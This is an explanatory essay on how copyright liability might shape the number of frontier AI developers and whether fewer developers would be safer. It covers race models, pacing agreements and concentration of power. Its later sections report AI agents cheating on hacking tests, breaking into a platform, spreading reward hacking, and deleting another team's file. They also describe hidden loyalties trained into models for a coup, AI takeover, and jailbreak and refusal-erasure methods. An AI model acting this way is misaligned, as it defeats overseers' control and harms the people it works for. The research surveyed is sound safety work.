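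To test the collection, the researchers trained Comma, a model with seven billion parameters, on two trillion tokens. It scored about 50% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25%. Meta's Llama 2 model of the same size, trained with similar computing power and no such limits on its data, scored about 46%. Comma was also better at writing code but clearly worse on a test of everyday common sense, perhaps because the Common Pile has few casual web pages where people describe ordinary life.

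Comma shows that a small model trained on openly licensed text can match one trained on unlicensed text. But Llama 2 was already two years old, and GPT-4 had scored 86% on the same exam in March 2023, so Comma was well short of even the 2023 frontier. Much of the gap comes from Comma's small size, since nobody has spent a frontier budget on openly licensed text. But there may not be enough of that text for a much larger model. The team had to repeat some sources many times to reach two trillion tokens, and Llama 3 used more than seven times as many.

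The French company Pleias assembled another collection, Common Corpus, which also contains about two trillion tokens. Much of it comes from digitised newspapers and books old enough to be out of copyright, so it has much more nineteenth-century prose than text about recent events. Pleias's first general models trained on it had at most three billion parameters.

Apertus, which two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025, is much larger, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. Its developers used public web pages, not just openly licensed text, but removed sites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, including pages collected before the owner objected. Apertus averaged 67.5% on a set of general language tests, about the same as the 67.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size, released in July 2024. It was still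 about a year behind Meta and further behind the best closed models.

Researchers connected with the Swiss project also measured how much performance a model loses when its developer respects website owners' objections. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan et al., 2025) compared pairs of small models, one trained with the objecting sites and one without. General knowledge was almost the same, but results in biomedicine fell when the training data excluded the major publishers. An entrant could probably honour opt-outs with little loss of general ability, then buy licences for the few specialised fields that matter to its customers. However, the models had only 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger one might benefit more from rare material.

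### Training abroad

Copyright law applies country by country, so a developer can choose where to make its training copies. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act has let companies copy works for data analysis, even for profit, as long as the purpose is not to enjoy the works themselves. The exception does not apply where copying would unreasonably harm the owner's interests. In 2024 guidance, the Japanese government gave copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis as an example of such harm, and urged developers to avoid known pirate sites.

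Singapore passed a similar exception in 2021. A developer there must have lawful access to the work, so it may not bypass a paywall. A contract cannot override the exception, so a newspaper could not enforce a ban on AI training in its terms of use against a subscriber who trains in Singapore.

Training in Tokyo would protect a company against claims over copies it makes there, but it would still have to bring the model to customers elsewhere. In November 2025, two European courts disagreed about whether a model can itself contain copies of its training data. Getty sued Stability AI in London and dropped its claim over training because it could not show that any had happened in Britain. The judge then held that the model was not an infringing copy, because it did not store Getty's pictures. A week later, in a case brought by the royalty society GEMA, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models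 did contain copies of German song lyrics they had memorised. If American judges adopt the Munich court's view, which Judge Alsup assumed in *Bartz*, training abroad will offer much less protection. It offers none against claims over output.

Training abroad to avoid liability might suit entrants better than incumbents. A company with no data centres can rent its first ones in Japan, while one that has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to American sites cannot easily move. Both would need a place with enough chips and electricity for a very large training run, which rules out much of Singapore.

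### Chinese models, synthetic data and efficiency

Chinese developers are largely out of reach of American copyright owners, because a US judgment is hard to collect from a company whose assets are in China. They can still be sued in the United States, as Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery did in California in September 2025, when they sued the Shanghai company MiniMax over its video generator. But a developer that only publishes its model's weights may have no US office or revenue.

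The best open-weight models now come from China and trail the strongest public models by some months. American start-ups can download them and build products without paying for their own training run. Even if liability discouraged American entrants, these models would still limit what the leading companies could charge for anything but the newest capabilities. But a start-up that hosts one might face a claim if courts decide that models contain copies of the works they were trained on, and its customers may not trust a Chinese model with sensitive work.

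Synthetic data, meaning text written by an AI model, offers another way around copyright. About 40% of the training text for Microsoft's Phi-4, a small model from December 2024, was synthetic, and the model scored about 85% on MMLU, far above Comma. But Microsoft generated much of that text with OpenAI's models, which OpenAI had trained on the books and articles now in dispute. OpenAI's terms also forbid customers from using its output to build competing models. An incumbent can generate synthetic data with its own best model, while an entrant has to rely on an open-weight one. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas add that synthetic data cannot fully replace varied real-world text, especially for unusual cases and new subjects.

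Better algorithms reduce the cost of training a model. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, matching the performance of a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $125 million in two years. This helps entrants catch up with old models, but it makes copyright liability larger relative to the cost of training, because damages depend on the number of works copied and do not fall when chips or algorithms improve. A $1.5 billion settlement would be 1.5 times the cost of the run today and 12 times the cost in two years.

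The Chinese developer DeepSeek is an extreme case. It said in December 2024 that the final training run for its V3 model cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. At the *Bartz* rate, that sum would pay for fewer than 1,900 books.

### When liability would decide who enters

Suppose an entrant can raise *M* dollars, needs *C* for computing and staff, and owes *L* for data before it has much revenue. Liability keeps it out only when

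*C* ≤ *M* < *C* + *L*.

The legal cost *L* excludes only entrants that can raise the computing cost *C* but not *C* + *L*. With *C* at $10 billion, that range starts at $10 billion, and the legal rule determines how far above it the range extends.

| What the entrant must do | Cost | Increase in the money it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and scan 482,000 books at $50 each | $24 million | 0.2% |
| Settle for copying them without permission, at $3,000 each | $1.4 billion | 14% |
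| License them for three years at HarperCollins's price | $2.4 billion | 24% |
| License seven million books for three years at that price | $35 billion | 350% |

Under a rule like Alsup's, liability would almost never keep a careful entrant out of the market. Having to license a few hundred thousand books would exclude only a company that could raise $10 billion but not $12.4 billion. Having to license millions of books would exclude nearly every company that doesn't already have large revenues.

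Investors who fear a lawsuit offer less money, so *M* falls as *L* rises, which makes the range wider than the table implies. But much of *L* is due late, which narrows the range. Anthropic, for example, owed its last instalment only after its revenue had grown more than tenfold. An entrant that had to pay for licences before training would have no such delay, so requiring licences in advance is harder on newcomers than damages of the same size several years later.

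The entrants that have given up so far mostly ran short of money for computing. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in June 2023, and nine months later Microsoft hired most of its staff. Adept, another start-up, said in June 2024 that training its own large models would have required too much attention to fundraising, and part of its team moved to Amazon. Neither company blamed copyright, though founders have little reason to publicize legal fears. But in 2023 and 2024 developers were still training on unlicensed text at almost no immediate cost, so computing was the more pressing expense.

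## The case that fewer frontier developers would be safer

If liability reduces the number of frontier developers, customers will probably pay more for AI. Some economists and philosophers think the world might still be safer, because a developer that fears being overtaken has less time for precautions. They worry about dangers such as people losing control of a very capable AI system, or criminals using one to attack computer networks or make biological weapons.

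### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model this argument mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*, where *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

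The result also depends on the importance of skill, µ, and on enmity, *e*. When µ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so at *e* = 1 a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is the extra danger in the races it would have won anyway, which is ε/*n*. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

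*s* = µ/(*en*), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*),

or zero if µ is at least *en*. More rivals make each team less careful because a team that seldom wins seldom suffers from its own carelessness, while the benefit of speed stays the same.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know every team's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when µ = 2 and *e* = 1.

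| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

Most of the increase comes from the first few added teams. Going from two teams to three adds at least 11 percentage points in every column, while going from five to ten adds at most 20 in total. If the model is right, removing one developer from a small field improves safety much more than removing one from a large field.

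The prediction weakens when skill matters more and teams care less about losing, and it can reverse when each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak. With ten teams the risk rises to 17%, because competition is then strong enough that even the strongest teams take risks.

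Frontier developers can test one another's released models, so they are closest to the case in which every team knows every other team's capability, although they cannot see what their rivals keep internal. In that case the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends only on its lead over the second-place team. With a lead of Δ, it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. Evenly matched teams therefore take no precautions, whether there are two of them or ten.

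Two close rivals may race as hard as ten, so having fewer teams helps only because it makes a comfortable lead more likely. With *n* teams, the average lead is µ/(*n* + 1), which is a third of µ with two teams and an eleventh with ten. A legal rule that drove out the developer in fifth place would not make the leader any more careful.

### Later models

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, more goes to speed and less to safety. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026),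 her university's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

In this model, more money per firm always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI safer only when there are few enough firms. This complicates the case for liability as a safety measure. A series of billion-dollar judgments might reduce the number of developers, but it would also leave the remaining ones with less money for safety, just when extra money would make AGI safer.

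Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies the race from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). A developer that gets there sooner has a better chance of commercial leadership but bears only part of the extra danger its speed creates.

| Developers | Computing spent on making AI more capable | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
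|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The percentages are illustrations rather than forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose other values so that three racing developers would match them. The comparisons within the table are more useful. Removing one of three developers lowers the risk by 22 points, while a speed limit that binds all three lowers it by 69 points. Halving the commercial advantage of arriving early would lower the risk with three developers to 49%, a slightly larger reduction than removing one of them would bring.

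Gan assumes that adding a developer does not add danger if everyone keeps the same pace. When he instead assumes that each developer adds a fixed amount of danger, developers may slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rises in all the cases he calculates, which go up to five developers.

Two frontier developers can sometimes avoid a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that watch each other's progress and can change speed at any time. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, only mutual restraint is stable. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities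 until release, because a firm that breaks restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

### The unilateralist's curse

Having many developers could be dangerous even if none of them wanted to beat the others. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who all want what is best for everyone, and who can each take an action that affects everyone. If each acts on their own judgment, the action will happen more often than it should. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, relates this to auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. The first developer to release a dangerous model will likewise tend to be the one that most underestimated the danger.

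Suppose each developer independently has a 5% chance of wrongly releasing something dangerous. The chance that at least one of *n* developers does so is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 14% with three developers, 23% with five and 40% with ten.

Real developers are not independent, because they hire one another's staff and use similar methods to train and test their models. If they all made exactly the same mistakes, the risk would be 5% however many developers there were, so the true effect of having fewer developers lies between zero and the effect calculated for independent ones. The calculation also counts developers instead of releases. If three large companies released as many new models as ten smaller ones would have, and every release were equally risky, having fewer companies would not reduce the risk.

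Bostrom and colleagues recommend that each person defer more to the group. In the example, if three developers could release a model only when at least two of them judged it safe, the chance of a wrong release would fall to about 0.7%, well below the 5% for a single developer deciding alone. The curse is therefore a better argument for giving developers a say over one another's releases than for having only one developer.

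Deferring to the group also has drawbacks, because the person who breaks with a consensus is sometimes right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle.

### Agreements, security and inspection

A smaller field should also make it easier to agree on a speed limit, which had a large effect in Gan's calculations. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic argued that a pause by a single lab would only change who leads. It said a credible slowdown would require several well-funded labs in different countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. If each party independently has a 90% chance of keeping such an agreement, the chance that all of them keep it is 73% with three parties and 35% with ten.

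Companies that can easily agree to slow development can also easily agree to raise prices, which is why competition regulators are suspicious of talks between competitors. The safety benefit of having few developers may therefore depend on governments permitting agreements about the pace of development while policing agreements about price.

Having fewer frontier developers could reduce the risk of a model being stolen. A thief who copied a frontier model's parameters could run it without the developer's safeguards, and would need to succeed only once. Ten developers give thieves more targets than three, and the poorest of the ten may have the weakest defences. But a large company may keep copies of its model in many data centres, so three large companies could have as many places to guard as ten smaller ones. Preventing theft also achieves little if another developer publishes an equally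 capable open-weight model.

A stronger reason to prefer a small number of developers is that few people have the skills to inspect a frontier model and judge whether it is safe. If a proper inspection takes a permanent team of ten, three developers would require 30 inspectors and 20 developers would require 200. A regulator could reduce the burden by inspecting only companies that use more than a set amount of computing power, so the number of inspectors needed would depend on how many companies are at the frontier rather than how many use AI.

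### The 2026 pacing proposals

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said developers might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The same month, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools for slowing down together.

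Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He was worried that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that a more capable group of agents behaving like OpenAI's could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, much as bank supervisors work inside some banks.
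2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of the second are legally difficult and would need government support. Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, soon backed his call, as Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Fudenberg and Koh write that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also backed it.

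Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies later agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

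These events are fair evidence that a small group can agree quickly. The heads of four leading developers supported a slowdown within weeks, and six companies were few enough to meet around one table. But the accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Gan attributes most of the danger to the lack of a speed limit. In his calculations for three racing developers, raising safety work from 5% to 25% of computing would cut the risk only from 75% to about 54%, because safer developers respond by racing faster. With a common speed limit as well, the same safety work would cut the risk to 4%.

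Amodei went further in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The essay disclosed that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the other principles Amodei wants in law, including risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each company.

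The difference between 14 days and 60 or more suggests how much less a company will do alone than under a rule that also binds its rivals. In Gan's calculations, when one of three developers slows almost to a halt and the others respond freely, the risk falls only to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve.

Amodei also has an interest in the outcome. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. A slowdown that preserved everyone's position would benefit the company in front. Bueno de Mesquita suggests, less suspiciously, that companies may want common rules because they relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. Both motives could be present, and we cannot infer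 from either whether the rules would work.

The same events are also evidence against relying on a small number of developers for safety. Only a few companies were developing frontier AI in 2026, and Karpf still described them as in an outright race for customers and investors' money.

### Rivals abroad

All six companies that signed the accord are American. The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot did not sign, and American copyright owners would struggle to collect damages from them. Liability might therefore reduce the number of frontier developers in the United States without reducing it much worldwide. It could also narrow American developers' lead over Chinese ones, and in the race model a smaller lead means fewer precautions.

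*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. That count overstates the difficulty, because hardly any of those programmes could pay for a frontier model today. The serious foreign competition comes from a few Chinese companies.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that cooperation between countries, perhaps combined with carefully designed deterrence, would be much less risky than trying to win a race. An agreement to cooperate would need the American and Chinese governments, however many companies each country had. Only once they had reached one would having fewer companies help, mainly by making it easier for each government to enforce the agreement at home.

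### Leads that nobody spends on safety

In the race model, a leader uses its whole lead to take precautions because the lead has no other use. A real company could use a comfortable lead to cut costs, win more customers or move further ahead. Even in Fudenberg and Koh's version, the leading firm races some distance beyond the safe level, then pauses until either safety research or its rival closes the gap.

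Anthropic's delay is an example of a leading company giving up some time for safety and security. Investors did not obviously mind. Parekh notes that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. But one delay of a few weeks is limited evidence, and Anthropic made it while publicly asking for rules that would slow its competitors too. A company with no close competitor would have more time for safety but less outside pressure to use it, and would also hold a great deal of power.

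Companies far behind the leader may also become more reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports this effect among human participants in a simplified race. Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves it out because it assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In reality, a company in third place can also release a dangerous system, so a market with one careful leader and two reckless followers could be riskier than the model implies.

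## The case that fewer frontier developers would be more dangerous

A developer without close rivals would have more time for precautions, but it would control AI systems nobody else could match. Some researchers worry more about what the people in charge of those systems could do with them than about accidents.

### Seizing power with AI

Anyone who wants to take over a country by force normally needs many soldiers to obey orders and many officials to keep the government running, and any of them can refuse. When hardliners tried to depose Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this protection even in established democracies, because AI systems could do the soldiers' and officials' work.

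A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey nobody else. The head of an AI company could train hidden loyalties into its models, so that military robots running on them pass every security test and later carry out a coup. Or a small group inside a company or government could keep the best models to itself and use their skill at hacking, weapons design and persuasion to gain power.

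Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research group that published the coup paper, explains why a lack of competitors would make this easier. Together, the two works suggest the following sequence:

1. One developer gets well ahead, perhaps because its models speed up work on their successors.
2. It keeps its best models for internal use, since no rival will take its customers if it does.
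3. A few executives or officials exploit those models, or train hidden loyalties into the ones the company sells. Hardly anyone outside has the expertise to notice.
4. The government comes to depend on the company's models for military and administrative work.
5. The group acts, and the people who might once have refused to help are no longer needed.

A close competitor would push the leader to release its models. It would also give the government another supplier and employ engineers able to examine those models. Forethought adds that a single project would work more closely with the US government, because senior officials would not have to divide their attention among several projects. The company and the state would then be less able to check each other.

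Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Suppose each supplier has a 10% chance of hiding a loyalty in its models, and a coup requires control of most of an army's systems. With one supplier, the risk is 10%. With three equal suppliers, a coup requires at least two to be compromised. The probability of that is 2.8%, and even then the two may be loyal to different people. But the chance that at least one supplier is compromised rises to 27%, so the policy works only if a third of the systems is too few for a coup.

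A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* thinks a human coup would also make it easier for AI systems to seize power for themselves, because the plotters would have to trust their AI with the takeover and could not easily use other people to supervise it.

Nobody has attempted such a coup, so the case rests on reasoning about systems more capable than today's. Forethought also compares one Western project with several, while copyright liability might reduce the number of developers from, say, six to four. Four companies could still expose one another's misconduct. The danger grows most when the last serious competitor disappears, and high costs would not necessarily leave only one company. Forethought points out that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two companies can split the revenue and both cover their costs.

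OpenAI acknowledged the concern in April 2026, when it contrasted a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence with one in which people hold power in a decentralised way, according to Agentic Phenomenology's *AGI/ASI Frontiers* (2026). Ball, in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, the first post on a blog by OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, quotes James Madison's doubt that "parchment barriers" can restrain power. Forethought similarly doubts that a charter would restrain a single project. The charter could require the project to share access and stay out of politics, but the project's leaders could drop those rules more easily than a company can ignore its competitors.

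### Shared faults

Relying on very few models would be risky even if everyone in charge of them were honest, because a fault in a model can affect all its users at once. The table shows a hypothetical case in which 1,000 hospitals use AI and each model has a 2% chance a year of a serious hidden fault.

| | One model | Five independent models, 200 hospitals each |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of hospitals affected per year | 20 | 20 |
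| Chance that any hospital is affected | 2% | 9.6% |
| Chance that most hospitals are affected | 2% | 0.008% |

If 1,000 hospitals use five models instead of one, failures are more frequent, but a failure at every hospital at once is very unlikely. Using five is better if harm grows faster than the number of hospitals that fail together. When 200 hospitals fail, the other 800 can take their patients, which is impossible when all 1,000 fail.

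Algorithmic monoculture is the reliance of many decision-makers on the same algorithm. The name comes from the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that monoculture can make decisions worse even when nothing goes wrong and the shared algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own evaluator or an algorithm that both can use. The firms then choose in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

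A small example shows how this can happen. There are two good candidates and one bad one.

| Where the ranking puts the bad candidate | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's own evaluator | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| The shared algorithm | 10% | 35% | 55% |

The algorithm makes a better first choice than a separate evaluator. But if both firms follow it, they hire its top two candidates, and one firm gets the bad candidate 45% of the time. With separate evaluators, the first firm hires the bad candidate 20% of the time. Otherwise the second firm has to choose between the bad candidate and the remaining good one, and it picks the bad one 30% of the time. The total risk is 20% + 80% × 30%, or 44%. Separate evaluators therefore do slightly better overall, but each firm would reduce its own risk by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm did.

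The loss here is only one percentage point. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) studies a more general version with any number of firms and sources of advice. It proves that when firms choose their advice selfishly, the total value of the people they hire is at least half of what it would be under the best possible arrangement. The guarantee requires each source to be more likely than not to put any two candidates in the right order. If there is no limit on how biased the sources can be, the loss can also be unlimited. This makes the guarantee less reassuring for frontier AI, where a model may have learned a systematic bias and attackers look for its weaknesses.

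Having several developers protects users only to the extent that their models fail in different ways, and they often fail in similar ones. Britain's AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking exercises and counted how often they broke the rules or went outside the permitted scope. All five cheated, in 7.8% to 14.1% of attempts, according to a Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). The institute treats such rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. When the models were not told to avoid cheating, all but one cheated, and 37.1% of the apparent successes involved cheating.

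Bad behaviour can also spread from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. If agents from different developers influence one another in the same way, using several suppliers will give less protection than the hospital example implies. It should still give some, because two models that each cheat 10% of the time may do so on different tasks.

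### Comparing suppliers

Customers can judge a product better when they can compare it with others. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which tests 20 models in 25 scenarios to see how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

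| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

If Gemini 3.8 Flash were the only model available, people might think it normal for AI agents to cheat most of the time. OpenAI's 0.8% cheating rate shows that a developer can do far better and gives Google's customers a reason to demand improvement or leave.

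The results do not show that more developers would make AI safer. Google's models alone cover almost the whole range, so comparing only those would have revealed most of it. The seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic, so a market with only those two developers would have kept the best-behaved models and lost the worst. The estimates are also imprecise. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

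The best supplier depends on the hazard. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. A hospital worried about sabotage might therefore choose a different developer than a software company worried about shortcuts would, and neither would have a choice if there were only one developer.

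Independent companies can still test a monopolist's models. Gray Swan, for example, pays for its public tests itself, although it also sells private ones to developers. But a bad result does less damage to a company whose customers have no alternative. Competitors also have reasons to look for faults in one another's models. Forethought expects some of them to publish safety research to appear more responsible than their rivals. Forethought calls this a race to the top but is unsure whether it would outweigh the pressure to cut corners.

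### Open-weight models and outside research

Researchers can learn more about a model if they have its weights than if they can only send questions to a company's servers. With the weights, they can examine its internal calculations, retrain it and repeat one another's experiments, and the developer cannot withdraw the model halfway through a study.

In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues examined 13 open-weight chat models. In each, they found a single pattern of internal activity that largely controlled whether the model refused a harmful request. Erasing the pattern made the model comply. This helped explain why safety training is fragile. Nobody outside the company that developed a closed model could have run the same experiment on it.

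Work on open models can also expose faults in closed ones. In 2023 Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and colleagues used the weights of open models to calculate strings of characters that made those models answer dangerous questions. The same strings often worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, whose weights were secret.

Criminals can use both discoveries, and they can remove an open-weight model's safeguards without anyone noticing. Open models also trail the frontier by some months, so they may not show dangerous behaviour that appears only in the most capable systems. To study that behaviour, researchers need access to closed models, and the companies that own those models decide who gets it. For outside research, the number of frontier developers matters less than whether at least one capable developer publishes its weights.

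### Regulatory capture

A regulator can come to serve the industry it was set up to control, which political scientists call regulatory capture. This is more likely when there are few companies, because each gains more from lobbying. If weakening a safety rule would save the industry $300 million, each of three equal companies would gain $100 million and might well pay for a campaign alone. If there were 60 equal companies, each would gain $5 million and would prefer to let the others pay.

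Regulators also rely on companies for information and trained staff. An AI inspector who hopes to move to industry has many possible employers in a large field. If there are only three, offending one is a much greater risk to the inspector's career.

In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Ali is more optimistic about controlling powerful suppliers. He points out that when American railroads carried 90% of the country's coal, states and Congress regulated their prices. He would consider similar measures for cloud computing, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about two-thirds of the market. For example, the three companies might have to serve all customers on equal terms or separate some parts of their businesses from others.

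The later history of railroad regulation is less encouraging. In 1935 Congress put interstate trucking under the railroads' regulator, with the railroads' support, and the agency limited the entry of new trucking companies for more than 40 years. Frontier AI regulation could develop similarly if established developers helped to write safety requirements that they already met and an entrant could not afford. Having many developers would not rule this out, since small firms can lobby through a trade association, but the developers' interests would be more likely to conflict.

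### Resilience

The safety case for having few developers depends partly on governments being able to keep dangerous AI in a few hands. In their influential 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach nonproliferation and think it would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They want governments to focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents whoever has the technology. For example, a company that makes DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences no matter which model designed them.

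*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that nonproliferation is brittle because it depends on one chokepoint. If the secrecy of the best models has a 10% chance of failing each year, it will probably fail within seven years, and nobody can recall a model once thieves have copied it. If an attacker instead has to get past three independent defences that each stop 60% of attempts, 6.4% of attacks succeed, rising to 16% if one defence collapses. Real defences are less independent than this, but when one fails, the others usually don't all fail with it.

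AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's view that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy. The disagreement matters because hospitals and water companies can take years to replace vulnerable systems. AI capabilities have improved quickly since 2025, so they may have little time to build defences. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede in their follow-up that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, which depends on better ordinary policymaking.

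This argument is a good reason not to rely on a small number of developers for safety, but a weaker reason to want many of them. Defenders need access to capable AI, and two or three companies could sell it to them. Having more developers would mainly reduce the chance that one company decides who gets access.

### Theft, misuse and supervision

More developers do mean more models to steal and more companies that might release something dangerous. How much this matters depends on the kind of disaster. Every additional developer adds some risk of terrorism, because a group might need only one stolen model to help it make a biological weapon. But more independent developers make a coup harder, since the people planning it need control over most of the important systems.

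Forethought thinks it is unclear whether merging the Western developers would reduce theft. A single project would probably have better security, but it would also be a more valuable target and might provoke earlier and more serious attacks. Forethought also sees no reason in principle why the US government could not provide strong security for several companies or require them to have it.

Governments can also inspect a few developers more closely than many, because qualified inspectors are scarce. But inspection is useful only if the regulator can act on what it finds. A government could suspend one of five developers while customers moved to the other four. If banks, hospitals and ministries all depended on one developer, suspending it might do more immediate harm than the fault inspectors had found.

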